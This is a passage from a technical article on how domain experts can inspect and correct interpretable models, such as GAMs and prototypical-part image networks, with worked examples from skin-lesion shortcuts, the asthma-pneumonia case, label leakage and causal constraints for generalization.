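After the inspection, the AUC on the recent data rose from 0.646 to 0.680. The gain probably came from removing five pair terms that nobody could interpret, since the model had reached 0.681 before the researchers added them. Removing the other 13 curves, which the physicians distrusted, left the AUC almost unchanged. On a second measure, which concentrates on the rare positive cases, the score fell from 0.130 to 0.119, well within the margin of error.

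Hegselmann and colleagues doubt that another team would have removed the same curves. Most curves had some flaw, and the original team kept 15 that it had marked as problematic. Its members also tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence.

### Letting the data set the numbers

An expert may know which features matter but not where to set a threshold. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked 14 university students to write decision rules for incomes, house prices and heart disease. Most students preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones, but they struggled to choose thresholds and often asked for help.

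The researchers then built CoExplain, which converts a user's rules into an equivalent neural network and trains it. The software can adjust only the rules' thresholds, or it can also rearrange the rules. A penalty keeps the result close to what the user wrote. In a study, 43 participants understood the model better when they could edit it than when they could only read its rules. Those using CoExplain needed fewer edits and less time than those editing by hand, and their rules came close to the best achievable performance.

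Studies of editing should also count the correct predictions that an edit turns into errors. *IDEA* (2026) represents a language model's decisions as weighted factors that experts can change. The researchers selected 100 cases that the system had got wrong, and the experts' edits corrected 38. Giving a language model equivalent advice in words corrected only 12. But every case in the sample was already an error, so the edits could not make the score worse. The same kind of sample in the Christchurch study would have included the 56 sites that were corrected and left out the 109 that became wrong.

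## Removing suspect evidence from an image classifier

An expert can redraw a GAM's age curve because age is a column in the data. An image classifier works from thousands of pixels, none of which means anything to a doctor on its own, so someone who suspects that a skin-cancer model relies on surgical ink has no curve to correct. Prototypical-part networks classify an image by comparing its parts with stored patches from the training images. The expert can look through these patches and object to some of them.

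### How the network reaches a prediction

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, the original network of this kind. It works in three steps.

1. An encoder, usually a standard convolutional network, converts the image into a coarse grid, for example 7 by 7. Each position holds a vector that describes that part of the image.
2. The network compares every position with a set of learned vectors, the prototypes, and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype.
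3. A final layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up into a score for each class. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities.

Write $f(x)_{a,b}$ for the vector at position $(a,b)$ and $p_j$ for a prototype. If each prototype counts only towards its own class, then

$$s_j(x) = \max_{a,b}\ \text{sim}\big(p_j,\, f(x)_{a,b}\big), \qquad \text{score}_c(x) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{class } c} w_j\, s_j(x).$$

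Suppose a photograph matches an auklet's crest with a similarity of 0.9 and its beak with 0.7, and the weights are 5 and 4. The auklet score is 4.5 + 2.8 = 7.3. If the albatross score is 5.4 and these are the only two classes, the network gives the auklet a probability of 87%.

Training needs only a label for each whole image. It pulls the prototypes of a class towards patches in that class's images and pushes them away from patches in other images. It also periodically replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of its class, so a person can see which image it came from. The display draws a box around the region that best matches the prototype.

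This procedure does not distinguish relevant features, such as a beak, from irrelevant ones, such as a watermark. A coloured mark that appears in every picture of one species makes an excellent prototype, because it is easy to match and appears in no pictures of other species. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) mentions similar shortcuts, such as text printed on lung X-rays and patches of sky, sea or foliage behind birds. It argues that a shortcut can affect the output only if some prototype recognises it, so correcting the prototypes should be enough.

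### Retraining with ProtoPDebug

Their tool, ProtoPDebug, shows the user each prototype on the training images that match it best. The user can mark a prototype as one to forget or one to keep. The software cuts out the region that contains 95% of the match and adds it to a list of forbidden or approved patches. It then retrains the network with two extra terms in the loss. The term for forgetting is

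$$\ell_{\text{for}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y=1}^{v}\ \max_{p \in P^y,\; q \in F_y} \text{act}(p, q),$$

where $v$ is the number of classes, $P^y$ holds the prototypes of class $y$, $F_y$ holds its forbidden patches, and act grows as two vectors get closer. The other term rewards prototypes that stay close to the approved patches. The user then inspects the new prototypes, and the cycle continues until they find nothing more to forget.

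A person can click on one blue square to flag the blue squares in every image, whereas earlier methods required someone to mark the irrelevant pixels image by image. But the forgetting term is a penalty, not a constraint, so the model can keep a forbidden patch if doing so lowers the rest of the loss enough. Each round of feedback also requires another round of training, which is the same interaction bottleneck as before.

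### An ellipsoid of final layers

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid the retraining. Their method, Proto-RSet, starts from one trained network and fixes its encoder and prototypes, so only the final weights can vary. The similarities $s_j(x)$ then act as ordinary numeric features, and fitting the weights is multiclass logistic regression. The good weight vectors therefore form roughly an ellipsoid around the best one, with the same formula as for a GAM with fixed bins. Donnelly and colleagues used a tolerance of 10% in most of their experiments.

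The formula requires the Hessian matrix $H$. With 200 classes and ten prototypes per class, a full final layer has 2,000 × 200 = 400,000 weights, and $H$ takes up 640 gigabytes. The researchers therefore let each prototype count only towards its own class, which reduces the layer to 2,000 weights and $H$ to 16 megabytes. (They give the sizes as 5.12 terabytes and 128 megabytes, apparently because they counted bits as bytes.) Computing the ellipsoid took under 20 minutes for each of 18 combinations of dataset and encoder, after 72 hours of training and tuning on a graphics processor.

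The researchers acknowledge that the result is a small part of the full Rashomon set. It leaves out every good network with a different encoder or different prototypes.

### Removing and requiring prototypes

To remove prototype $j$, the program sets $w_j = 0$. The weight vectors that satisfy this equation form a plane, and the plane cuts the ellipsoid in a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can go on to remove more. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, the requirement is infeasible and the program reports this. With $w^*$ for the best weights and $Q$ for the ellipsoid's matrix, as before, the test takes one line:

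$$\frac{(w^*_j)^2}{(Q^{-1})_{jj}} \le 1.$$

The left side is the share of the tolerance that the removal uses up when the other weights adjust as well as they can.

Those adjustments matter. Suppose two auklet prototypes, one of the beak and one of the whole head, tend to match the same photographs. Both have a weight of 1 in the best model, and

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.6 \\ 1.6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

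Setting the beak's weight to zero and changing nothing else gives a value of 2, twice what the tolerance allows. If the head's weight also rises to 1.8, the value drops to 0.72 and the model stays in the set. The head prototype can compensate because it carries much of the same information. If the two prototypes matched unrelated photographs, so that the 1.6 became 0, no adjustment would help, and the program would reject the removal.

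Donnelly and colleagues show the same effect in real models. Removing one bird prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looks fairly different. For the least auklet, removing one prototype raised a neighbour's weight from 5.0 to 9.0.

The user can also require a prototype to have a weight of at least $\alpha$. The search works as it does for a monotone GAM, but with the condition $w_j \ge \alpha$ for every required prototype. In the example, requiring a weight of 1.5 for the beak lowers the head's weight to 0.6 and uses 18% of the tolerance. The program applies these requirements after all the removals, because the part of an ellipsoid on one side of a plane is no longer an ellipsoid.

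If no model meets the user's requirements, the program can add more prototypes. It picks random patches from the training images, encodes them as new prototypes, recomputes the ellipsoid and applies the same requirements again. The encoder doesn't change.

In tests on images of birds, cars and dogs, the researchers removed up to 100 random prototypes one after another. Test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, and each removal took a few seconds at most. Setting the removed prototypes' weights to zero without adjusting the other weights lowered accuracy. At least one slower method that refits the final layer also preserved accuracy, though the paper's text and a caption disagree about which one. The main advantage over refitting is therefore speed.

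### Coloured squares on birds

For a user study, Donnelly and colleagues planted a shortcut in CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, by adding a coloured square to every training image of the first 100 species. Each species had its own colour, and the squares were placed at random. From the networks they trained on these images, they chose the one with the largest gap between training and validation accuracy, which they took as a sign that it relied on the squares. They counted 27 of its 1,509 prototypes as clearly about squares.

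The researchers recruited participants online and told them to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a coloured patch. Of the 51 people who finished, they rejected 20 for finding at most two of the 27 prototypes or for removing more than two from images without a square. The other 31 removed an average of 80.8 prototypes (standard deviation 44.6) in an average of 33.6 minutes. The researchers then gave each participant's list to three other methods.

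| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in validation accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Set weights to zero | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Penalise the removed weights and retrain the final layer | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

ProtoPDebug is poorly suited to use in a meeting because a single pass took 93.7 minutes, while Proto-RSet took 2.1 minutes for all the updates a participant requested. The difference matters less for a one-off correction, because participants spent most of the half hour looking at prototypes. Retraining only the final layer took 8.4 minutes and reduced accuracy about as little as Proto-RSet did, but it does not guarantee that the removed weights stay at zero.

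ProtoPDebug's average gain of 0.8 points means little, because the results varied so much across the 31 participants that the standard error is about 1.9 points. Some of its models became substantially less accurate, so others must have improved. Retraining may have let the encoder learn details of the birds that the squares had made unnecessary, which a fixed encoder can't do.

The participants needed no knowledge of birds, because the shortcut was conspicuous and they knew beforehand what it looked like. They also removed three times as many prototypes as the researchers considered clearly about squares. This apparently did little harm, which is better evidence that many of the 1,509 prototypes were redundant than that the participants judged well.

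Because the validation images had no squares, a model could keep a stable score on them and still respond to squares. The stable score shows only that the removals did little damage to ordinary bird recognition. One could test for a remaining response by pasting the rhinoceros auklet's orange square onto photographs of other species and counting how many the model now labels as auklets. Donnelly and colleagues report no such test, but they did inspect the prototypes of the models built from the feedback of one participant who had found all 27. In the ProtoPDebug model, 21 prototypes still focused mostly on squares. The Proto-RSet model had seven such prototypes, all of which the participant had overlooked.

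### A rejected removal in a skin-lesion model

The other case study uses HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion photographs in seven diagnostic categories. The trained network had 21 prototypes. Donnelly and colleagues, who describe their refinement as non-expert, picked out ten that focused on areas outside the lesion or duplicated another prototype. The program removed nine, leaving 12, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. A gain that small could easily be chance, but the model became much quicker to read with no apparent loss of accuracy.

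The program rejected the tenth removal. When the researchers deleted that prototype anyway, computed a new ellipsoid and repeated the other nine removals, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They interpret the rejection as a success because the user tried to impose a change that the data strongly contradict, and the program prevented the loss of accuracy. In their conclusion, they call such changes unreasonable.

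Their appendix makes this interpretation hard to maintain. They sampled 25 new prototypes, found that nine showed mainly background, and removed those nine along with all ten original suspects. The remaining 27 prototypes gave exactly the original accuracy of 70.4%. The requirement could therefore be met with the same encoder and data, and the only obstacle was that the first collection lacked a substitute for the rejected prototype. Perhaps that prototype was one of the last for its category. Each prototype counts only towards its own category, and there were so few for the seven categories that deleting one could leave a category with almost nothing to match.

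After a rejected removal, the user should therefore sample more prototypes before concluding anything about the disease. The ellipsoid is also an approximation, so if the value is only slightly above 1, the user should refit the final layer without the prototype and compute the actual loss.

### When the accuracy guarantee protects a shortcut

Even if no substitute turns up, the prototype may still be a shortcut, because a shortcut can predict the label very well. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) used 20,394 skin images from a public archive. Coloured patches stuck to the skin appear in 8,349 of the 17,881 benign images and in none of the 2,513 malignant ones. On these data, a prototype of a coloured patch identifies nearly half of the benign images without labelling any malignant image as benign.

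Suppose a model that looks only at lesions has an average loss of 0.30, with or without a patch in the picture. A patch prototype lets the model classify the 8,349 patched images with near certainty, so their loss drops to about zero and the overall average drops to

$$0.30 \times \frac{20{,}394 - 8{,}349}{20{,}394} \approx 0.177.$$

With a tolerance of 10%, the ceiling is 0.195, and the model that looks only at lesions is far outside the set. The program would report that the patch prototype can't be removed. Test images from the same archive would seem to confirm this, because accuracy would drop without the prototype. The better the shortcut predicts on these data, the more clearly the program rejects its removal.

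The tolerance would have to be about 70% to admit the lesion-only model, which would also admit many poor models. Donnelly and colleagues loosened the tolerance to 20% in the bird study, reasoning that the loss on images with squares was a less accurate guide to performance. But they knew about the squares because they had added them. In the skin study they kept the tolerance at 10%, although they suspected that some prototypes relied on background.

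The expert needs a test on images where the suspect evidence carries no information, such as lesions from a clinic that doesn't use patches, or the same photographs with the patches covered. The analyst could also compute the ellipsoid from a small set of images in which patches are equally common in benign and malignant cases. Using the shortcut would then no longer lower the loss, and a rejection would be better evidence that the prototype shows something about the lesion.

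### What a fixed encoder lets through

Le and colleagues tried something similar with an ordinary image classifier. They trained a ResNet-50 on the archive, then refitted only its last layer on 240 images, 60 for each combination of diagnosis and presence or absence of a patch. Since no malignant images had patches, they pasted patches onto some of them.

| Test images | Accuracy before refitting | Accuracy after refitting |
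|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy in the worst group rose by 21 points, but some of this gain is probably unrelated to patches. Benign images outnumber malignant ones by more than seven to one in the training data but not among the 240 images used for refitting, so refitting makes the model more likely to predict cancer, and accuracy on benign images without patches fell by 17 points.

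The last row suggests that patches still influence the refitted model, which recognises 98.6% of malignant lesions with a patch and 85.8% without one. If the model ignored patches, the two figures should be about equal. The last layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

Le and colleagues also examined what individual encoder features respond to. Some respond only to patches, and refitting gave these a weight of zero. Others respond only to lesions. But some respond to the lesion when there is no patch and to the patch when there is one, and refitting kept several of these. Changing the weight of such a feature changes the influence of both lesion and patch. The researchers warn that their activation maps may be inaccurate. Their network has no prototypes, but Proto-RSet also changes only the final layer, so it would have the same difficulty with features that respond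 to both.

The boxes in a prototypical-part network may not reveal such mixtures to an expert, because each position in the encoder's grid also draws on the surrounding image. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, altered only the pixels outside a prototype's box and searched for the changes that would weaken the match most. In one of their bird examples, the similarity fell by 75%. An ordinary patch or ruler might matter much less than changes chosen this way, but the result does show that a box around a lesion doesn't prove the evidence came from the lesion. Bontempelli and colleagues are right that a shortcut has to pass through some prototype, but an expert may not be able to see which one.

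Reweighting can then undo the expert's correction. When the expert removes the patch prototype, the program raises the weights of the prototypes that best replace it on the training images. A "lesion" prototype whose similarity also rises when a patch is present would replace it well. The same thing happened with the borrower's debt in euros and dollars, except that a GAM shows both curves, while the mixed prototype looks like an ordinary lesion prototype. An analyst can check for this by pasting a patch onto images that have none and recording which of the remaining similarities change.

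Sacha and colleagues propose a remedy applied during training. The network processes each image twice, the second time with everything outside the matching region masked, and a penalty applies if the two similarity maps differ. This changes the encoder, so it must be done before the ellipsoid is computed.

### Follow-up work and the missing clinicians

No published study seems to have given Proto-RSet to dermatologists, or tested a model refined with it on lesions from a clinic whose images lack the suspected artefacts. Related work has addressed parts of the problem.

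*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) lets users split a prototype that mixes two things. The software copies the prototype, the user sorts its best-matching image regions into two groups, and training adjusts each copy to one group while the rest of the network stays fixed. If a prototype matches lesions in some photographs and coloured patches in others, splitting it could give a doctor one prototype to keep and one to remove. Splitting would help less if a single position in the grid already blends the two. The user study covered birds, cars and pets, but no medical images.

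*Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026) makes the correction during training. Its model keeps one set of prototypes for lesions and another for artefacts, and is penalised for any information the two sets share. Accuracy fell when the researchers dropped the penalty or merged the sets. The method changes the encoder, but the algorithm, rather than a doctor, separates disease from artefact.

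*Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (2025) lets doctors discard irrelevant prototypes during training and draw a box to direct the model's attention. For chest X-rays, *GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) adds a check on the doctor's box. When the doctor marks a region and names a finding, the program averages the similarity to each known finding inside the box. It issues a warning if another finding's average is more than 0.05 above that of the named one.

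At a favourable setting, the check caught 85% of simulated labelling errors, but far fewer when the researchers limited false alarms to a clinically realistic rate. It also has the same weakness as a rejected removal, because it tests the expert's input against what the model has already learned, so if the model has learned a shortcut, the check may warn a doctor who is right.

The regions these X-ray models highlight are also a poor guide for doctors. On images of active tuberculosis, a prototype's best-matching point fell inside the marked lesion only 11.7% of the time, averaged over three training runs. That was about twice the rate of two other interpretable designs.

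## Using causal knowledge to choose a model

A dermatologist can see that a coloured patch is not part of a lesion. Asthma is harder to judge because it does matter for someone with pneumonia, but models trained on pneumonia records have learned that it lowers the risk of death. To see what is wrong with such a model, an expert has to know how the records were produced and what the hospital will use the model for.

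### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that produced readable rules learned that patients with asthma have a lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana's later talk, *Transparent ML* (2017), adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

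The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks. The regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the pattern's weight and change it. They could also have removed the pattern from the networks, for instance by retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried about patterns they didn't know about. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, a network might have learned to classify them as low-risk patients who could be sent home.

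Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained new models on another of the project's datasets, the same 14,199 patients as in the GAM Changer example, of whom 10.9% died. The AUC on test patients was 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for a random forest, 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.854 for a GAM and 0.858 for a GAM with pair terms. These scores are too close to give much reason to prefer one model. In the GAM with pair terms, asthma again lowered the predicted risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original researchers had not noticed the last two effects. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these conditions also receive earlier and more intensive care.

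Whether the asthma effect is an error depends on the use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited model correct for insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs a different number. The model estimates

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}),$$

where the patients received the usual treatment, but the hospital needs

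$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma},\ do(\text{send home})),$$

where *do* means that the hospital imposes the choice. If hospitals admit nearly every pneumonia patient with asthma, their records contain almost no evidence about the second number, however many records there are. And as Caruana and colleagues point out, it is usually unethical to vary patients' care just to collect better data. That is why the usual repair is cautious. When Wang and colleagues deleted the asthma effect with GAM Changer, they gave these patients an average risk, although one could argue that the true risk is higher.

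### Why monitoring the score is not enough

A harmful model can still predict well after a hospital starts using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an example from cancer care. A clinic gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It trains a model on past records to predict who will live another six months, then treats only the patients with good prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinic stops treating the patients who benefit most.

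Suppose half of the patients have each kind of tumour. With treatment, 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group survive for six months. Without treatment, only 30% of the fast group survive that long. The new policy causes 20 more deaths within six months for every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the patients it predicted would die now die more often.

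In the pneumonia case the AUC would probably fall, since patients the model rated as safe would die at home. Monitoring would then reveal the problem, but only after the deaths. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after deployment, the model was useless for the decision, because the new treatment policy can't have changed the outcomes in any group.

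An expert therefore has to apply causal knowledge before deployment. Some causal requirements can be tested on an ordinary predictive model.

### Excluding features recorded too late

A model can only use what the hospital knows at the moment of the decision. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect of using later information by predicting deaths in hospital only from diagnostic billing codes, which staff don't finalise until after discharge. Of the 422,534 admissions in the data, 2% ended in death.

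Logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees all reached an AUC of about 0.97, better than published models that also used many other features. Cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the codes with the largest weights. Nobody could have used these predictions, because the codes partly describe the outcome. Yet such codes are common in published work. The team reviewed well-cited studies based on the same hospital's data, and 37 of the 92 that predicted an outcome of the current admission had used them, even though the data's documentation includes an explicit warning against it.

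Models that use a late feature are easy to filter out, but it is hard to find out which features are late. Some hospitals mark conditions as "present on admission", but staff add that mark after they have assigned the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the computer system stored each value, and asking clinicians about the rest.

A doctor's orders can also leak information. If a sepsis model responds to an order for antibiotics, it only reflects the doctor's existing suspicion. In two recent evaluations, leakage from such orders explains little of the model's performance. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems. The range fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers compared the model's warnings with the first sign that a clinician had recognised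 sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), ignoring all predictions made after orders for blood cultures and antibiotics slightly lowered the AUC for one definition of sepsis and left it unchanged for the other two.

The asthma feature passes this test because doctors know about a patient's asthma before they decide on admission. The treatment that follows affects only the outcome.

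### Requiring stable performance across sites and periods

A shortcut often depends on local habits, so an expert may require a model to predict about equally well at several hospitals or in several years. An earlier version of the sepsis model in the four-site study had AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside evaluations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The best result alone would have been very misleading about how well the model predicted elsewhere.

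The test needs recorded outcomes from places that differ in the relevant way. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* proves stability under small shifts, so adding more hospitals of the same kind hardly separates the candidates.

A stable pattern can also mislead. If every hospital sends pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, a model that links asthma to lower risk will predict well at all of them. Similar patterns appear in other studies. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* found that 21.6% of patients with severe sepsis and stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. A meta-analysis of Spanish COVID-19 patients, *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* (2024), found 22% lower odds of death for people with asthma. Neither figure shows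 that better care was the reason, or that it would be safe to send these patients home.

Stability at the tested sites doesn't guarantee stability at the next one, either. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) gives an example in which an outcome occurs whenever a hidden cause is at least zero. The model's only input is the cause plus an offset that differs between sites, like readings from badly calibrated instruments. The offsets at the two training sites are 1 and 2, and the cases there happen to be distributed so that a cut-off of 1.5 classifies all of them correctly. At a third site the offset is 0, and the cases with the outcome have readings spread evenly between 0 and 2, so the same cut-off misses three quarters of them.

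### Changing the input on purpose

An analyst can also change one thing in the input and check whether the prediction responds as it should. For images this requires an editing tool. *RoentMod* (Cooke and Jung, 2025) describes one that adds a chosen disease to a chest X-ray and preserves the unrelated anatomy. If someone adds fluid around the lungs and the predicted risk of a fracture goes up, the model has probably learned that the two often occur in the same patients. The test can mislead, because a model might react to traces of the editing, much as the refitted skin-cancer model may have learned to recognise pasted patches.

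With tabular data, the analyst only has to change a value. Switching asthma from "no" to "yes" in the pneumonia model lowers the predicted risk, so this test detects what the other two missed. It requires no outcome data because it examines only the model, but someone has to know how the prediction should change. Even when a feature causes the outcome, raising it often should not raise the prediction.

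### When the sign of an effect misleads

Suppose that smoking doubles the risk of pneumonia, from 10% to 20%. A clinic records whether each patient smokes and whether they have a cough. Pneumonia makes 90% of patients cough, whether they smoke or not. But smoking itself also causes coughing, so 60% of smokers without pneumonia cough, compared with 10% of non-smokers without it. With 1,000 smokers and 1,000 non-smokers, the records look like this:

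| Group | Patients | With pneumonia | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers, no cough | 820 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Smokers, no cough | 340 | 20 | 5.9% |
| Non-smokers, cough | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| Smokers, cough | 660 | 180 | 27% |

Among patients with a cough, smokers have a lower risk of illness. This pattern in the data is real, but it doesn't mean that smoking is protective. Smokers often cough for reasons other than illness, while non-smokers usually cough because they are ill.

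An expert who knows that smoking causes pneumonia might require that smoking never lower the predicted risk. The best model under this monotonicity constraint gives both coughing groups the same risk, 270/840 or about 32%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.106, compared with 0.102 for a model that reproduces the table. With a multiplicative tolerance of 5%, both models are in the Rashomon set, and a filter for monotonicity keeps the one with the worse score.

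If the clinic can X-ray 180 patients and uses the unconstrained model to choose them, it X-rays the coughing non-smokers and finds 90 cases. The constrained model gives all 840 coughing patients the same risk, so X-raying 180 of them finds about 58 cases on average. The unconstrained model also doesn't rely on a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. If another clinic has more smokers, the four risks stay the same as long as smoking, pneumonia and coughing influence each other in the same way.

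The expert's mistake was to apply a statement about causes to a model that also contains an effect. *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (2012) uses a more careful definition of a monotonicity constraint, in which raising one cause must shift the outcome upwards for every combination of the *other causes*. A cough is a consequence of pneumonia, so this definition does not cover a comparison of smokers and non-smokers who both cough. Multiplying the signs along the arrows of a causal diagram is not enough to work out the sign in such cases, and *Minimal sufficient causation and directed acyclic graphs* (2009) calls the rules for them "more subtle".

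Before imposing a direction, the expert should therefore ask whether it holds between two patients who are alike on everything else in the model. Which risk the model should predict also depends on how it will be used. An X-ray doesn't change who has pneumonia, so the clinic wants the ordinary risk given what it can see. In the asthma case, the hospital was going to change the patients' treatment, so the ordinary risk was the wrong quantity.

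### Keeping only the causes

The clinic could avoid the problem by dropping the cough and predicting from smoking alone. The constraint would then be correct, but the effects of a disease are often its best predictors, and here the Brier score would rise to 0.125.

Experts sometimes hope that a model restricted to causes will at least stay more accurate in new places. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education and politics. They used published research and expert advice to pick out the features that almost certainly influence the outcome and a larger set of "arguably causal" ones. For diabetes, the first set included education and past smoking, and the second added obesity and diet. They left high blood pressure out of both sets because diabetes contributes to it.

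In all 16 tasks, models with every feature were more accurate than models with only the causal ones, both on the original population and on a new one. Accuracy fell at least as much for the causal models when they moved to the new population. Adding effects of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy there. The strict selection kept only five of 7,491 features for predicting deaths in hospital, but the larger set, which had 1,445 features for that task, was no more accurate than the full set either.

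In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that these datasets gave causal models little chance to do better. In three of the tasks, many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income data, were among those whose relationship with the outcome changed the most. For many of the other features, that relationship hardly changed. Either the labels were wrong or an unrecorded variable influenced both the feature and the outcome.

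Machlanski and colleagues illustrate the point with the formula

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r} + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the cause, $\mathbf{r}$ holds the other features, and $s$ is 1 in the training data. (They call $\mathbf{r}$ non-causal, which is a little odd in a formula where it helps to produce $y$.) When $s$ stays at 1, the model with all features wins, and when it flips to −1, the causal model wins. One can also work out where the lead changes. If the features are independent with a variance of 1, the model with all features has an extra squared error of $(1-s)^2\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2$, and the causal model has $s^2\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2$. The two are equal at $s = 0.5$. The causal model is better only if the other features lose more than half of their influence, which agrees with Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, where only a strong shift favoured the causes.

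Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *When Shifts Happen*. A hidden factor may influence both the features and the outcome, and may be more common in one place than another. Features that are neither causes nor effects can carry information about this factor and so help a model adjust. In their comparison on the new populations, boosted trees had an accuracy of 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features, so most of the gain came from the arguably causal features. An expert who removes everything that isn't certainly a cause is therefore likely to lose accuracy without any benefit. Removing a feature only when there is a specific reason to expect its relationship with the outcome to change is safer.

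### When the sound model is not in the set

Suppose the expert does have such a reason, and a model that uses a shortcut is right in 98% of cases while one that uses only lasting causes is right in 94%. With an additive tolerance of two points, the set includes only models that are right in at least 96% of cases. This excludes the sound model, so no filter, display or search within the set can find it. The rejected removal of a prototype showed the same problem, because a strong shortcut makes its removal look infeasible.

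The sound model can still be the better choice. If the shortcut stops working for a share $b$ of future cases and the first model gets half of those cases right, its accuracy is $0.98(1-b) + 0.5b$. This falls below 94% once $b$ exceeds about 8%.

The simplest remedy is to widen the tolerance, and four percentage points are enough here. On the multiplicative scale that is a tolerance of 200%, because a 6% error rate is three times a 2% error rate. The wider set also includes every other model between 94% and 98% accuracy, and many of these may use the same shortcut or just fit the data less well. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) widens the threshold for a different reason, so that chance variation in the sample doesn't exclude a good model, and notes that the resulting sets can be large. A wider tolerance makes sense if the expert has to see models before recognising a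 good one, but it is unnecessary if the expert can already name the shortcut, because the analyst can then delete that feature and find the best remaining model.

New data can show which model is better if they come from the place where the model will be used. Suppose the shortcut fails for half of the patients there, so the first model is right 74% of the time. On 50 new cases, the first model would get about 37 right on average and the sound model about 47, and the sound model would almost always score higher.

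Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out how many new cases such a choice takes. In their skin cancer example, the expert knows that one symptom looks different in the new population because skin tones differ, but doesn't know whether a second symptom also looks different. This leaves two candidate models: one that uses only the causes and one that also uses the second symptom. The researchers train both on the large original dataset, then choose between them using data from a few labelled patients in the new population.

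For linear regression, they show that this works if the gap $\Delta$ between the best candidate's expected loss and that of the others is at least of the order

$$\Delta \gtrsim \frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of new cases. They also need enough original data and a limit on how much the features' distribution changes. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest loss on the new cases may need a gap of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 would then take about 10,000 new cases instead of 100. Below their threshold, no method can reliably find the better candidate, although a wrong choice between the two also costs little. Causal knowledge helps here by shortening the list of candidates, even when it is too incomplete to pick one.

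For the asthma model, though, the relevant new cases would be patients a hospital had sent home, and a hospital that suspects this is dangerous can't send patients home just to collect data.

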